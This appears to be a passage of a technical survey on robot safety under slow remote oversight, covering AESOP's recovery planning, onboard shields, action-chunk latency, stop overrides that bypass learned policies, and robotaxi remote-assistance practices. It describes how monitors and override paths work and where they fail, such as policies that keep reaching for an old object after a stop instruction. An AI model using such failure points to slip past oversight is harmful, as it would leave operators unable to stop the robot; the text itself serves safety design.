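A shield that uses only positions and speeds can check whether the robot will stop before a puddle, but not whether the puddle is acid. A large model or a person can often judge such a scene, but may take many seconds to answer, and by then the robot may be unable to carry out the decision.

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 2 m/s when its camera detects a burst drum 30 m ahead, with a side bay 12 m ahead. A remote model needs 15 s to determine that the robot should pull into the bay. If the robot keeps driving, it passes the bay after 6 s and reaches the drum just as the answer arrives. If it slows to 0.7 m/s as soon as it detects something odd, it can still stop about a metre short of the bay when the answer arrives.

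### How AESOP buys time

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, present AESOP, a method that makes a robot slow down in this way automatically. It combines a fast detector on the robot, a slow reasoner that can run in the cloud, and a planner that keeps several fallbacks available while the reasoner works.

The detector compares each scene with earlier ones. An object detector lists the objects in the camera image, and a small language model turns the list into an *embedding*, a string of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The robot stores the embeddings from earlier trouble-free operation. If even the closest stored embeddings differ too much from the new one, the detector raises an alarm. On the team's drone computer, the two steps together take about 53 ms.

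An alarm means only that the scene is unusual. In most of the tests, the team set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary scenes pass, so one in twenty triggers a false alarm. A robot that meets a new ordinary scene every minute would raise about 24 false alarms in an eight-hour shift, so it can't abandon its task at every alarm.

The slow reasoner, a large language model, decides whether each alarm is harmless or dangerous. It receives a description of the scene and a numbered list of fallbacks, and returns the number of a fallback, or zero to carry on. The design assumes the answer takes at most *K* time steps.

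The planner uses *model predictive control*: at every step it plans the next *T* steps, carries out the first action and plans again. It plans one trajectory that continues the task and one to each *recovery region*, such as a landing site, where the robot can remain safely. If *u*ⁱ(*t*+*k*) is the action that recovery plan *i* prescribes *k* steps from now, then any two recovery plans *i* and *j* must satisfy

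*u*ⁱ(*t*+*k*) = *u*ʲ(*t*+*k*) for *k* = 0, …, *K*.

The plans begin the same way and then branch, so the choice between them can wait until they diverge. The task plan has to share only its first action with the others, so the robot still heads for its goal in normal operation.

When the detector raises an alarm, the planner fixes the list of fallbacks. After *k* steps of waiting, it plans with a trunk of *K* − *k* steps and a total length of *T* − *k*. The robot may keep moving towards its goal as long as every fallback on the list stays reachable. This requirement usually makes it slow down.

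### The theorem

AESOP's guarantee assumes that the robot moves exactly as its model predicts and that the slow reasoner responds within *K* steps. It also assumes that the robot starts with a plan that reaches at least one recovery region, and that from every state in a recovery region, some action keeps the robot in that region.

The theorem then guarantees three things. The robot never breaks its limits on states and actions, such as keeping clear of known obstacles. It can always reach at least one recovery region. If the reasoner picks a fallback, the robot reaches that fallback's recovery region within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm and stays there.

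The proof reuses the previous recovery plan. In normal operation, the planner can drop the action it has just carried out and add a final action that keeps the robot in the region. During the wait, it only has to drop the first action, because the trunk and the total length both shrink by one step.

The theorem guarantees at least one fallback at the moment of the alarm, which may be fewer than the tree suggests. In normal operation the plans must share a trunk of full length, but once the robot takes an action, the old trunk is one step short, and two old plans may not share the next step. A single plan doesn't have to match another, so it always remains available. With only that fallback, the reasoner can either use it or carry on. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and report that several simple fallbacks did stay available in their tests.

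### What happened to the drones

The main test was 500 simulated drone flights with four possible landing places: two grassy fields, a rooftop and a parking lot. A hazard appeared at a random moment, and the team assumed the language model would answer within 1.5 s. With AESOP, the drone reached the landing place the model chose in 100% of flights. A planner that kept recovery plans ready but ignored the model's delay did so in 23%, and one that looked for an escape only after the model answered did so in 15%.

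The theorem predicts the 100% when its assumptions hold, and the simulation enforced them. The failures are more informative. In one, the drone could reach the fields when the detector raised the alarm, but it flew on while the model was computing its answer. When the answer came, the drone tried to turn back for a field and crash-landed.

The planner that scored 23% comes from the earlier *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), which proves that the robot stays safe if the fallback starts at the alarm. In this comparison, the planner waited for the language model and then tried to follow its choice, even if the robot could by then reach only a different landing place. A robot that switched to the landing place it could still reach would probably have done much better than 23%, even without AESOP.

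The team also flew a real quadrotor, with GPT-3.5 in the cloud as the slow reasoner. When other drones blocked its landing box, it diverted to a second box or a holding zone. When an unfamiliar keyboard lay on the floor, it slowed down, got the all-clear and landed as planned. Air pushed up from the second box disturbed the landing, an effect that the planner's model of the drone left out. The theorem's first assumption was therefore false in the laboratory, although the disturbance caused only a small hop.

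### How slow the reasoner is

The assumed 1.5 s delay came from another group's measurements of GPT-4 with a conversational prompt. When Sinha and colleagues timed GPT-4 reasoning step by step about a scene, it took 18.9 s on average. A drone flying at 2.5 m/s covers under 4 m in 1.5 s and 47 m in 18.9 s. The simulated drone planned only 4 s ahead, so its plans would have ended long before an answer that took 18.9 s arrived.

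Those figures are from 2024, but the strongest models of late 2026 are no faster, because they reason for longer. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) timed thousands of requests, including the time spent waiting at the provider. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, collects more timings for GPT-6 Astra. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to plan for a simulated rover. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight models steer a robot through simulated city streets.

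| Model and task | Response time | Warehouse robot travels, at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, judging a scene (2024) | 3.1 s (mean) | 6 m |
| GPT-4, judging a scene (2024) | 18.9 s (mean) | 38 m |
| GPT-6 Astra, city streets | 7.7 s | 15 m |
| GPT-6 Astra, handling objects | 14.0–15.4 s (median) | 28–31 m |
| GPT-6 Astra, generating a walk | 39.9 s (mean) | 80 m |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rover planning | 16.1 s (median) | 32 m |
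| Fable, city streets, medium effort | 5.8 s | 12 m |
| Fable, city streets, higher effort | 51.9 s | 104 m |

A monitor that only has to pick a fallback from a short list might be faster, but the 2026 tests didn't time one. *K* still has to cover slow answers as well as typical ones, and in the object-handling tests, one response in ten took more than 44 to 46 s. To stay short of the side bay for 46 s, the warehouse robot would have to slow to about a quarter of a metre per second or stop.

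A working network adds little to these times, since even the multi-second delays on public 5G are short compared with 15 s of reasoning. During an outage, however, no answer arrives. The same scheme can be used with a human monitor, with a *K* of perhaps 20 s, judging by the slowest average in the takeover studies.

Faster hardware would help somewhat. *Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark of timed robot tasks, simulated different output speeds for GPT-6 Astra. Raising the speed from 35 to 3,000 tokens (word fragments) a second increased the model's success rate from 5.7% to 18.0%, though speeds above 1,000 added little.

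### What the robot does while it waits

A robot that can safely stand still can easily keep its fallbacks available by braking and waiting. AESOP matters more for a drone that drains its battery by hovering or a car in a motorway lane, and for any robot that would otherwise halt at every false alarm.

Even standing still may not be safe. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) observes that designers rarely specify whether a robot should hold its position, continue its last command or retreat while a model reasons. Many simulators hide the problem by freezing the world during each decision. On Xu and colleagues' hardest routes, the robot averaged 3.3 collisions per trip when the world was frozen during decisions and 40.7 when it kept moving. About 84% of the collisions in the moving world happened while the robot was waiting for the model. Increasing the models' reasoning effort raised that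 average to 62.0, because the extra waiting caused more collisions than the better decisions prevented.

In those trials, only the model controlled the robot, so no onboard system could move it out of the way. The robot's own obstacle avoidance should stay on while the monitor decides, as it should during a takeover.

### Asking before the alarm

Another way to deal with a slow model is to query it in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) does this with FORTRESS, a successor to AESOP. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks possible landing places in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs, and the drone stores their coordinates. Another model lists what could go wrong in these surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature". Each query takes 3.7 to 15.7 s, but nothing urgent depends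 on it.

When an alarm comes, the drone compares the descriptions of nearby objects with the stored list of dangers, which takes 11 ms. It then plans a path that avoids any objects that match, which takes 1.28 s on average. If it finds no safe path to one landing site, it tries the next.

Answers prepared in advance can also go out of date. A roof that was empty a minute ago may now have people on it, so the planner has to check again with current sensor data. With a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version of this check recognised 82% of the unsafe descriptions and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, a slow reasoning model that judged each description on the spot, recognised all the unsafe ones but flagged 30% of the safe ones. The quick check is therefore a reasonable way to choose a path in the first second, and a slower model could review the choice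 afterwards.

### Four ways out of the guarantee

**The detector misses the hazard.** Without an alarm, the robot never queries the slow reasoner. In simulated driving, AESOP's best text-based detector caught 95% of hazards, but only after the team had corrected the list of objects in each image. With the uncorrected lists, its accuracy was about 70%, partly because the object detector was trained on real photographs and the test images were synthetic. The smaller language model that ran on the real drone caught 69% of hazards even with corrected lists. The local default for this failure is a shield and a speed limit that stay on regardless of the detector's output. A remote monitor can also inspect every scene it receives instead of waiting for alarms, and let the robot's permission expire if it detects a problem.

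**The answer comes after *K*.** For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues set *K* at 4.3 s because 95% of 500 trial queries finished within that time. If 5% of answers are late, the warehouse robot with 24 false alarms a shift would get about one late answer per shift. When that happens, the robot reaches the end of the tree's trunk without an answer, and AESOP has no rule for choosing a branch. Sinha and colleagues leave that to future work. The robot needs a default branch, chosen before the wait begins, and an onboard timer that starts it when *K* runs out. If the answer arrives later, the robot should treat it as a new proposal and check it from scratch.

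*Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) removes the need for *K*. The robot calculates the latest moment at which it could switch from its current plan to braking and still stay clear of walls and people, representing each pedestrian as a disc that grows with time. It brakes at that moment unless the model has already supplied a new route that has passed the same check. The model ran on the robot in these tests, but the deadline depends only on the robot's clock, so it would work equally well for a remote model.

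In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never collided with anything while it was moving. Driving on until the deadline also cut late arrivals by up to 64% compared with stopping while the monitor decided. But the simulated pedestrians never gave way, and in 23% of the main missions one of them walked into the robot after it had stopped. Real people usually walk around a stopped robot. The disc sizes also come from simulated pedestrians, so the guaranteed probability of staying clear applies only to people who move like them.

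**The robot has no known recovery region.** AESOP's theorem assumes an initial plan that reaches one, and without such a plan the planner has no fallback to preserve. The robot must therefore stay put by default, and take off or enter the aisle only if it can reach a safe place without help. That place must also stay safe for as long as the robot might need it. The holding zone in the drone experiment meets that condition only until the battery runs low.

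**The monitor's answer can be wrong.** In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 reasoning step by step called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. Newer models may well do better, but that can't be proved with a theorem about the planner. If every fallback on the list is safe, choosing the wrong one only wastes time. Wrongly answering "carry on", as GPT-4 did in 11% of the dangerous scenes, is dangerous because it ends the robot's caution. The robot should therefore keep its shield active after an all-clear, and the all-clear should lapse if the scene changes. A fallback can also be unsafe in a way that the robot's geometry checks can't detect, such as landing on a flat roof above a fire. The robot can avoid such a hazard only if it recognises it by itself.

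### Dropping stale advice

Some remote advice arrives several times a second, and a robot can ignore it when it is late. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes such a design. A learned policy and other onboard programs propose 16 short action sequences. A larger model, on the robot or on a nearby server, predicts the progress and collision risk of each sequence and ranks them. A shield on the robot then removes every sequence that fails fixed checks on collisions, joint limits, stability and stopping distance. The robot carries out the start of the best-ranked sequence that remains.

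The robot never waits for the ranking. If the latest ranking is more than 300 ms old or the link fails, the robot uses only its own proposals and the shield. Since the ranking can only reorder actions that the shield permits, the robot enforces the same safety rules with or without it.

If the shield rejects every candidate action, the robot makes a safe stop, which the stopping-distance check keeps available. The robot can then back up to the last point where it had a permitted action, search again with more candidates, or call a person.

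Zhong and colleagues measured decision times on real computers. The median was 165 ms with a server on the local network and 590 ms when everything ran on the robot. The shield always ran on the robot and took 14 ms. About 0.4% of decisions missed the 300 ms limit. At one decision every 165 ms, the robot would fall back on its own proposals about every 40 s.

They tested the behaviour only in simulation, with a robot arm and 600 attempts per setting.

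| Setting | Tasks completed | Attempts with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard policy alone | 54% | 18% |
| Ranking, no shield | 59% | 9% |
| Shield, no ranking | 55% | 4% |
| Shield and ranking | 62% | 3% |

The third row approximates the case of a robot that has lost its remote advice. The robot completes fewer tasks than it does with the advice, but its collision rate is nearly the same. Zhong and colleagues warn that the shield can still miss a transparent obstacle, a payload that lengthens the stopping distance, or a person who steps into the path after the check.

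The shield's 300 ms limit would rule out every answer from a model that takes 15 s to respond, so the shield can't replace AESOP. A robot could use both, with the shield checking every action and AESOP's recovery tree keeping safe fallbacks available in the rare cases that need a slow model.

### Who chooses and who guarantees

In both designs, the remote side chooses among options and the robot guarantees that each option is safe. For the burst drum, the robot would send its picture, a numbered request, the fallbacks it can still reach (stop here, turn back or pull into the bay) and when each one expires. The monitor replies with the request number and a choice. The robot obeys only if the request is still open and the choice still passes the robot's own checks.

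The remote monitor should choose a goal and leave the movements to the robot, as in supervisory control. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends instructions such as "place the cup on the shelf" rather than a fixed set of joint angles, because such instructions stay valid when the scene shifts slightly.

Sometimes the best response isn't on the robot's list of fallbacks. For example, the monitor may have data showing that a fire door behind the robot is open. It can propose that route, but the robot should add it to the list only after its planner has found a safe way there, just as Iqbal's robot checks each new route before taking it. Even an excellent monitor is therefore of little use if the robot's only safe fallback is to stop.

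## What late commands do to learned robot policies

AESOP keeps safe fallbacks available while a slow monitor decides, but the robot still has to switch to the chosen fallback when the decision arrives. By then, many learned policies have queued the robot's next movements.

### Action chunks and action age

A *vision-language-action model* is a learned policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Running the model usually takes longer than the gap between commands. In an example from *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot needs a command every 20 ms, but its model, π0, takes 76 ms to run on a fast graphics card. Such a model therefore outputs an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions that the robot carries out while the model computes the next chunk.

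The actions in a chunk get older as the robot works through them. *When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026) defines *action age* as the time between a camera image and the execution of an action computed from it. It equals the computing delay plus the time the action waits in its chunk. In the paper's setup, the model outputs chunks of 50 actions, the robot carries out 20 actions a second, and a new chunk replaces the old one after every ten actions. Even if the model takes no time to run, the actions are up to 450 ms old. With a 400 ms computing delay, they are 400 to 850 ms old. The warehouse robot covers 1.7 m in 850 ms at its top speed of 2 m/s.

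If the model runs on a server, action age also includes network travel time in each direction and any wait for other robots. In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) ran ten robot arms from one graphics processor. Computing chunks for several robots at once uses the processor more efficiently but delays every chunk in the batch. A robot that keeps following its old chunk acts on outdated images, while one that stops at a set limit runs out of actions and pauses. Both problems affected tasks with moving objects more than tasks with stationary ones. Pausing is usually safer, as it is when a permission expires.

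### Cancelling what is already queued

If the software passes a stop order to the policy as a new instruction, the order has no effect until the policy computes its next chunk. In Liu and Thapa Magar's setup, that computation could be half a second away, and it takes 221 ms on a consumer graphics card. The warehouse robot would drive about 1.4 m in that time, before its brakes responded. The order should therefore act between the queue and the motors, where it can block an action that the policy has already chosen.

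The robot also has to empty its queue of actions, or it will continue the old movement when the stop ends. *MotorMind* (2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside a robot's main program and can send a STOP alert. The robot finishes its current action and discards the rest, so if it has picked up the wrong object, it won't place it. Stopping between actions is fast enough for that mistake, but a gripper closing on a person's hand has to stop mid-action.

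If the policy runs on a server, a chunk that the server began computing before the stop may arrive 200 ms after it and refill the queue, even if the robot has already emptied it. Each chunk should therefore carry the time of the image it was computed from, so that the robot can reject any chunk based on an image from before the override.

Chunks also help a remote monitor by showing what the robot is about to do. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes a monitor that judges camera images together with the upcoming actions, since two scenes can look alike but call for different actions. If the robot sends each chunk with its image, the monitor has most of the action record that a delayed safety check needs. That record is reliable only for the part of each chunk that the robot will carry out before replacing it.

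### Why the stop has to bypass the policy

A learned policy may carry on with its old task even after its queued actions are discarded. *DeRail* (2026) tested this by changing the instruction while a robot was moving, for example from picking up a red block to picking up a blue one. At the switch, all queued actions were discarded and the policy's short-term memory was cleared. On one set of simulated tasks, π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, completed the new task 90% of the time if the switch came after 10 steps but only 34% of the time if it came after 25. On a harder set, it succeeded in 5.8% of attempts when the switch came after 15 to 21 steps. The arm often kept moving toward the old object.

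The likely reason is that in ordinary training demonstrations, a gripper close to an object almost always goes on to grasp it, so the policy learns to continue whatever action the image suggests. The researchers also trained a policy on the instruction "remain still" and gave it that instruction in the middle of a task. If the gripper was already near an object, the policy often kept reaching for it.

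The proposed remedy runs the policy twice on the same image, once with the new instruction and once with an instruction for the task it tends to do instead, then amplifies the difference between the two outputs. This raised the rate from 5.8% to 54.6%, which is useful for changing a robot's task but far too unreliable for stopping a robot. A stop mechanism that acts next to the motors works whether or not the policy follows instructions.

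### Delay combined with an unfamiliar view

Liu and Thapa Magar tested how much harm stale actions do. In a simulator, π0.5 controlled an arm that had to put a black bowl on a plate, in ten versions of the task. They moved the main camera around the table by 0, 30, 45 or 60 degrees from its position in the training data and added a delay of 0, 50, 100, 200 or 400 ms. They ran each of the 20 combinations from the same 200 starting situations with the same random numbers, for 4,000 episodes in total.

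An episode counted as having a safety violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, the table or a fixture with more than 150 newtons. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation and the share in which the robot completed the task.

| Camera shift | Violations, no delay | Violations, 200 ms | Violations, 400 ms | Success, no delay | Success, 400 ms |
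|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.5% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 97.0% | 91.5% |
| 30° | 7.5% | 8.0% | 17.5% | 89.0% | 45.0% |
| 45° | 6.0% | 13.5% | 35.5% | 76.0% | 22.5% |
| 60° | 21.5% | 37.5% | 58.5% | 57.5% | 6.0% |

In the familiar camera view, a 400 ms delay added 3.5 percentage points to the violation rate. With the camera shifted 60°, the same delay added 37 points, 33.5 more than in the familiar view (95% confidence interval 25 to 43). In one episode, the robot succeeded safely with either the delay or the shifted camera alone. With both, the arm swept across the table, knocked a second bowl 19 cm and pressed on the table with 201 newtons of force.

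The pattern held in all ten versions of the task at 60°, though the extra risk ranged from 5 to 70 points. The delay also made failures more dangerous. Under the 60° shift, the share of failed episodes that included a violation rose from 44% with no delay to 62% with a 400 ms delay.

### Why the risks compound

Liu and Thapa Magar explain the result with a threshold. Suppose each episode starts with some safety margin, such as the clearance between the arm and the nearest bowl. The camera shift uses up an amount *x* of it and the delay an amount *y*, and a violation occurs when the total exceeds the margin. If *F*(*m*) is the probability that the margin is smaller than *m*, the extra risk from combining the two is

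[*F*(*x* + *y*) − *F*(*y*)] − [*F*(*x*) − *F*(0)].

This is positive if *F* gets steeper as *m* grows. For example, if the chance that the clearance is less than *m* centimetres is (*m*/10)², an error of 3 cm causes a violation 9% of the time. Two such errors add up to 6 cm and cause a violation 36% of the time, which is twice the sum of their separate risks.

This argument applies only while most episodes still have margin. Once nearly every episode fails, *F* levels off and further errors add little. The argument also doesn't show that the shift and the delay use up margin independently. The shift made successive chunks differ more where they covered the same future moments, and an unsteady policy may lose more margin with each millisecond of delay. But at any one camera position, the episodes with the least steady chunks weren't the ones that delay harmed most. A monitor that checks only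 for this kind of unsteadiness would therefore miss many of the cases where delay is dangerous.

The delay did the most harm in unfamiliar situations, which is where a monitor has to intervene most often. Under the 60° shift, a 200 ms delay raised violations from 21.5% to 37.5%, though the same delay would look harmless in a test in a familiar scene.

The experiment varied inference delay (the time the model takes to compute), not network delay. If the policy runs on a server, the difference is small, because a given delay makes an action equally old whether it comes from computation or transmission. But the simulated delay was constant, and real networks would add jitter and lost messages. If the policy runs on the robot and only the monitor is remote, network delay makes the override late but doesn't affect the age of the policy's own actions. The threshold argument still suggests that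 a late override does the most harm when the policy has already used up the margin, but the experiment didn't test overrides. It also covered only one policy and one kind of task, in simulation.

### Steering from the cloud with old images

Several systems from 2026 let a robot use a remote model or operator despite delays. They raise the share of tasks the robot completes, sometimes by a lot, but none guarantees that the robot won't hit someone.

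**Correcting for the robot's own movement.** A cloud navigation model might locate a doorway 3 m straight ahead of the robot. If the robot has driven 1 m forward since it took the picture, the doorway is now 2 m ahead, and if the robot has also turned, the doorway is off to one side. In *AsyncShield* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the robot records its recent positions. When a route arrives, the robot looks up where it was when it took the image and converts the route to its present position. A small learned controller on the robot then follows the route, using a laser scanner to avoid obstacles.

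In simulation, one message in ten took 0.5 to 1.5 s, 15% were lost and short outages took up 5% of the time. On this poor network, the robot reached its goal in 76.7% of runs, compared with 36.7% without the position correction and 16.7% when it followed the old routes directly. A real four-legged robot succeeded in 80–90% of trials with three different cloud models, up from 25–40%.

The correction accounts for the robot's movement but not for a person who has since stepped into the doorway. Only the onboard controller can respond to that person. Its training limits the average time it spends too close to obstacles, so some runs can still end in a collision.

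**Checking queued actions on the robot.** In *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (Nguyen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the cloud sends up to ten future actions, each with a prediction of the robot's state when it carries out that action. Every 20 ms, the robot compares its actual state with the prediction. If the difference is within a set tolerance, it carries out the action. Otherwise, it discards the whole queue, holds still and asks for a new plan. The queue gets longer while the predictions are accurate and shorter after an error.

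With a simulated round trip of about 150 ms, the arm completed two of three tasks every time, whereas an arm that waited for the cloud at every step never did. That test used perfect predictions from recorded demonstrations. A fixed queue of ten actions with no check did just as well on those two tasks, so the check didn't account for the success. With learned predictions, the system cut the arm's idle time on one task by over 60% compared with waiting at every step.

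This system comes closest of these to what an override needs, because the robot can cancel its own queue within one control step without hearing from the cloud. But its check only measures whether events match the cloud's prediction, so it passes a dangerous action if its outcome matches that prediction. It also can't detect a hand that isn't represented in the quantities it compares.

**Splitting the model in two.** *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends task summaries over the network instead of actions. A large model in the cloud turns an old image and the instruction into a numerical summary of the task, and a small network on the robot combines the latest summary with the current image to choose an action. In training, the team paired old images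 with the correct action for the present moment, so the large model learned to describe things that change slowly, such as the goal.

In simulation, with images up to 40 steps old, the robot completed 64 to 78% of tasks, depending on the task set. No comparison method completed more than 6.4% on any set. With an extra second of delay, a real arm put a toy bear in a box in 8 of 10 attempts, and in 7 of 10 when someone also moved the bear during the attempt. The comparison method failed every attempt at that delay.

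This tolerance is a drawback for oversight because the robot uses the latest summary however old it is. If new summaries stop arriving, the robot carries on with the old task. An instruction to stop sent through the cloud model would have no effect until a new summary arrived. Peng and colleagues say that real deployments still need time stamps and a local fallback for long disconnections, both of which an expiring permission would provide.

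**Switching between operator and policy.** In *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026), a program on the robot decides whether a remote operator or an onboard policy is in control. It tracks latency, jitter and packet loss, and uses camera images to estimate whether the task is progressing, has stalled or has gone wrong. A small neural network trained on experts' decisions predicts when control should switch. After each switch, the program waits briefly before allowing another.

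The team varied the connection every eight seconds, from good to completely cut off. The table shows the results of ten attempts per method in each setting.

| Who is in control | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Mean time when successful, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 90% | 100% | 28 s |
| Onboard policy only | 60% | 50% | 60 s |
| TEAR | 90% | 90% | 64 s |

With TEAR, the operator was in control for only 20% of the steps in simulation and 27% on the real arm. However, nine successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 60 to 98%. Supervisors also switched control by hand four times during the real trials. In a separate test on recorded episodes, the program predicted only two of the seven moments when an expert had changed control.

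The program also seems better at detecting a bad link than a failing policy. Latency, jitter and loss had all risen clearly before experts took control from the operator, but none of the visual signs had changed by a statistically significant amount before they took it from the policy. A poor link therefore tends to leave the policy in control when a remote person is least able to check it. That is reasonable for sorting toy ducks, but a robot near people should slow down or start its fallback controller then. A stop order also shouldn't go through the switching program, because it could arrive during the waiting time.

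### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar states

Even a timely and correct override can cause the policy to fail afterwards. A policy trained on demonstrations has learned what to do in the states people showed it. If a safety filter pushes the arm sideways around an obstacle, the arm may end up in a state the demonstrations don't include, and the policy's next actions can be useless.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this on a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. They used a control barrier function to keep the gripper clear of the obstacle. They trained π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on 200 demonstrations per task and made 20 attempts in each setting. The paired figures below are for the sponge and the drawer, respectively.

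| Demonstrations | Filter | Attempts without a collision | Completed without a collision, π0.5 | Completed without a collision, GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | No | 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Direct path only | Yes | 100% | 5%, 5% | 40%, 40% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | Yes | 100% | 65%, 75% | 75%, 70% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | Yes | 100% | 75%, 90% | 75%, 90% |

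The filter prevented every collision, but π0.5 seldom finished its tasks with the filter on. Without it, π0.5 completed 30% of the sponge attempts and 45% of the drawer attempts, but hit the obstacle each time.

Varying the demonstrations solved most of the problem without increasing their number. People moved the arm along curved paths, or to the left or right of the direct one, so the policy learned to continue from more places. Varied demonstrations of one task also helped with another. When half the training data showed varied ways of moving the sponge and the other half showed only the direct path to the drawer, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of attempts.

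The policies still needed the filter after training. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, the policies with varied training avoided collisions in 65 to 80% of attempts with familiar obstacles and 35 to 50% with unfamiliar ones. The filter protects only against obstacles the robot's cameras detect, and it models the gripper but not the rest of the arm.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes another approach, in which policies learn by trial and error with the same filter that will correct them in use, so they learn to avoid needless corrections. The designers must know the filter in advance. Varied demonstrations work without that knowledge, so they are better suited to a human monitor, whose corrections are harder to reproduce in training.

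Huang and colleagues' filter used fresh measurements on the robot. A remote monitor's corrections would come later and be larger, so they would probably push the robot further from the states its policy was trained on. The experiment didn't include network delay, so the 65 to 90% in the table may be too optimistic for a remote override.

Simple hand-written controllers can have the same problem. In the block-stacking tests in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), most failures occurred because the filter moved the gripper into a pose from which the controller could no longer grasp the block.

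### Handing control back

Each override therefore risks spoiling a task that would have gone well. In *Back on Track* (2026), a monitor intervened in 94% of the runs that a policy would have failed and 16% of those it would have completed. The interventions rescued 369 runs and ruined 102.

That trade-off gets worse as policies improve. Suppose a policy succeeds 99% of the time and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. In 10,000 runs, the monitor would intervene in 94 of the 100 runs that would have failed and 1,584 of those that would have succeeded. Nearly all its interventions would be unnecessary, so what happens after an intervention would matter more than how well the monitor detects failures.

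After an override, the policy should discard the rest of its old action chunk and resume from a fresh image. If it has memory, it also needs a record of when it wasn't in control. Otherwise it could treat the results of the override as results of its own commands. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) models this for drones by recording which controller chose each action.

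Whether the arm should first return to its starting position depends on what has changed. In *DeRail*, policies followed a new instruction much better early in a movement than late, so backing away from the old object would probably help when the goal has changed. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) found the opposite when only the view changed, for example because the camera shifted or the lights dimmed. Ten policies did better when they continued from where they were than when the arm and the policy's memory were reset to the start of the task, because resetting lost useful progress.

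A robot that finishes an interrupted task may not have recovered. In the same tests, which also included moved objects and new obstacles, the change stayed in place after the robot completed the affected instruction, and the policies were then 5 to 17 points less likely to complete the next one. A monitor that checks the robot less closely after the first success would do so while the robot is still more likely than usual to fail.

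## Remote oversight of driverless cars and drones in service

Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and remote staff help when the onboard system can't find a way to proceed. At most operators, these staff answer questions and suggest routes but avoid steering the car, and the onboard system decides whether to act on their replies.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote oversight works. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its remote staff can only advise, much as a dispatcher advises a human driver (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The other six companies also sent letters.

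### What remote staff may do

In the lightest form of intervention, a remote agent answers a request from the car. According to Waymo's letter, the next free agent with the right training replies to each request and then returns to a common pool. Agents don't watch particular cars. Some requests only need someone to check whether the cabin is clean. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests by itself before an agent answers.

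An agent may also propose a path. Motional's letter describes a car that stops in a congested pickup area and sends the agent a plan for getting out. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row. Motional's staff can also direct a car to stop while they assess an emergency scene.

Tesla goes further and lets staff drive the car remotely. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. The operator can start driving only when the car is stationary and the onboard system grants access, and the speed limit is 10 mph. With the half-second loop delay that researchers measured over 5G, a car at 10 mph would travel about 2.2 m before braking and about 4 m in total before stopping, so much of the safety comes from the speed limit. Tesla's service had only 59 cars in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi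 Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), so it gives little evidence about remote driving in a large fleet.

Waymo has a similar tool for a car stuck in a fast lane beside the shoulder. A specialist can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

The table combines the letters with latency figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which followed up with the companies.

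| Company | Most that remote staff can do | One-way latency | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Suggest a path; creep at 2 mph | 150 ms (US staff), 250 ms (staff abroad) | Drives on to a place where it can pull over |
| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph | Not given | Not given |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | Can pull over by itself |
| Motional | Suggest a path, direct a stop | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Moves to or holds a safe position |
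| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Not given |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | Comes to a safe state |
| Aurora | Give advice | Not given | Not given; pulls off the freeway if nobody answers |

Markey didn't write to Baidu, whose Apollo Go robotaxis run mainly in China. In 2020, Baidu presented a 5G remote-driving system that lets a person take over a car that can't continue. The presentation shows that Baidu has this capability, but not how often staff use it in the current fleet or at what latency.

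### How much the latency matters

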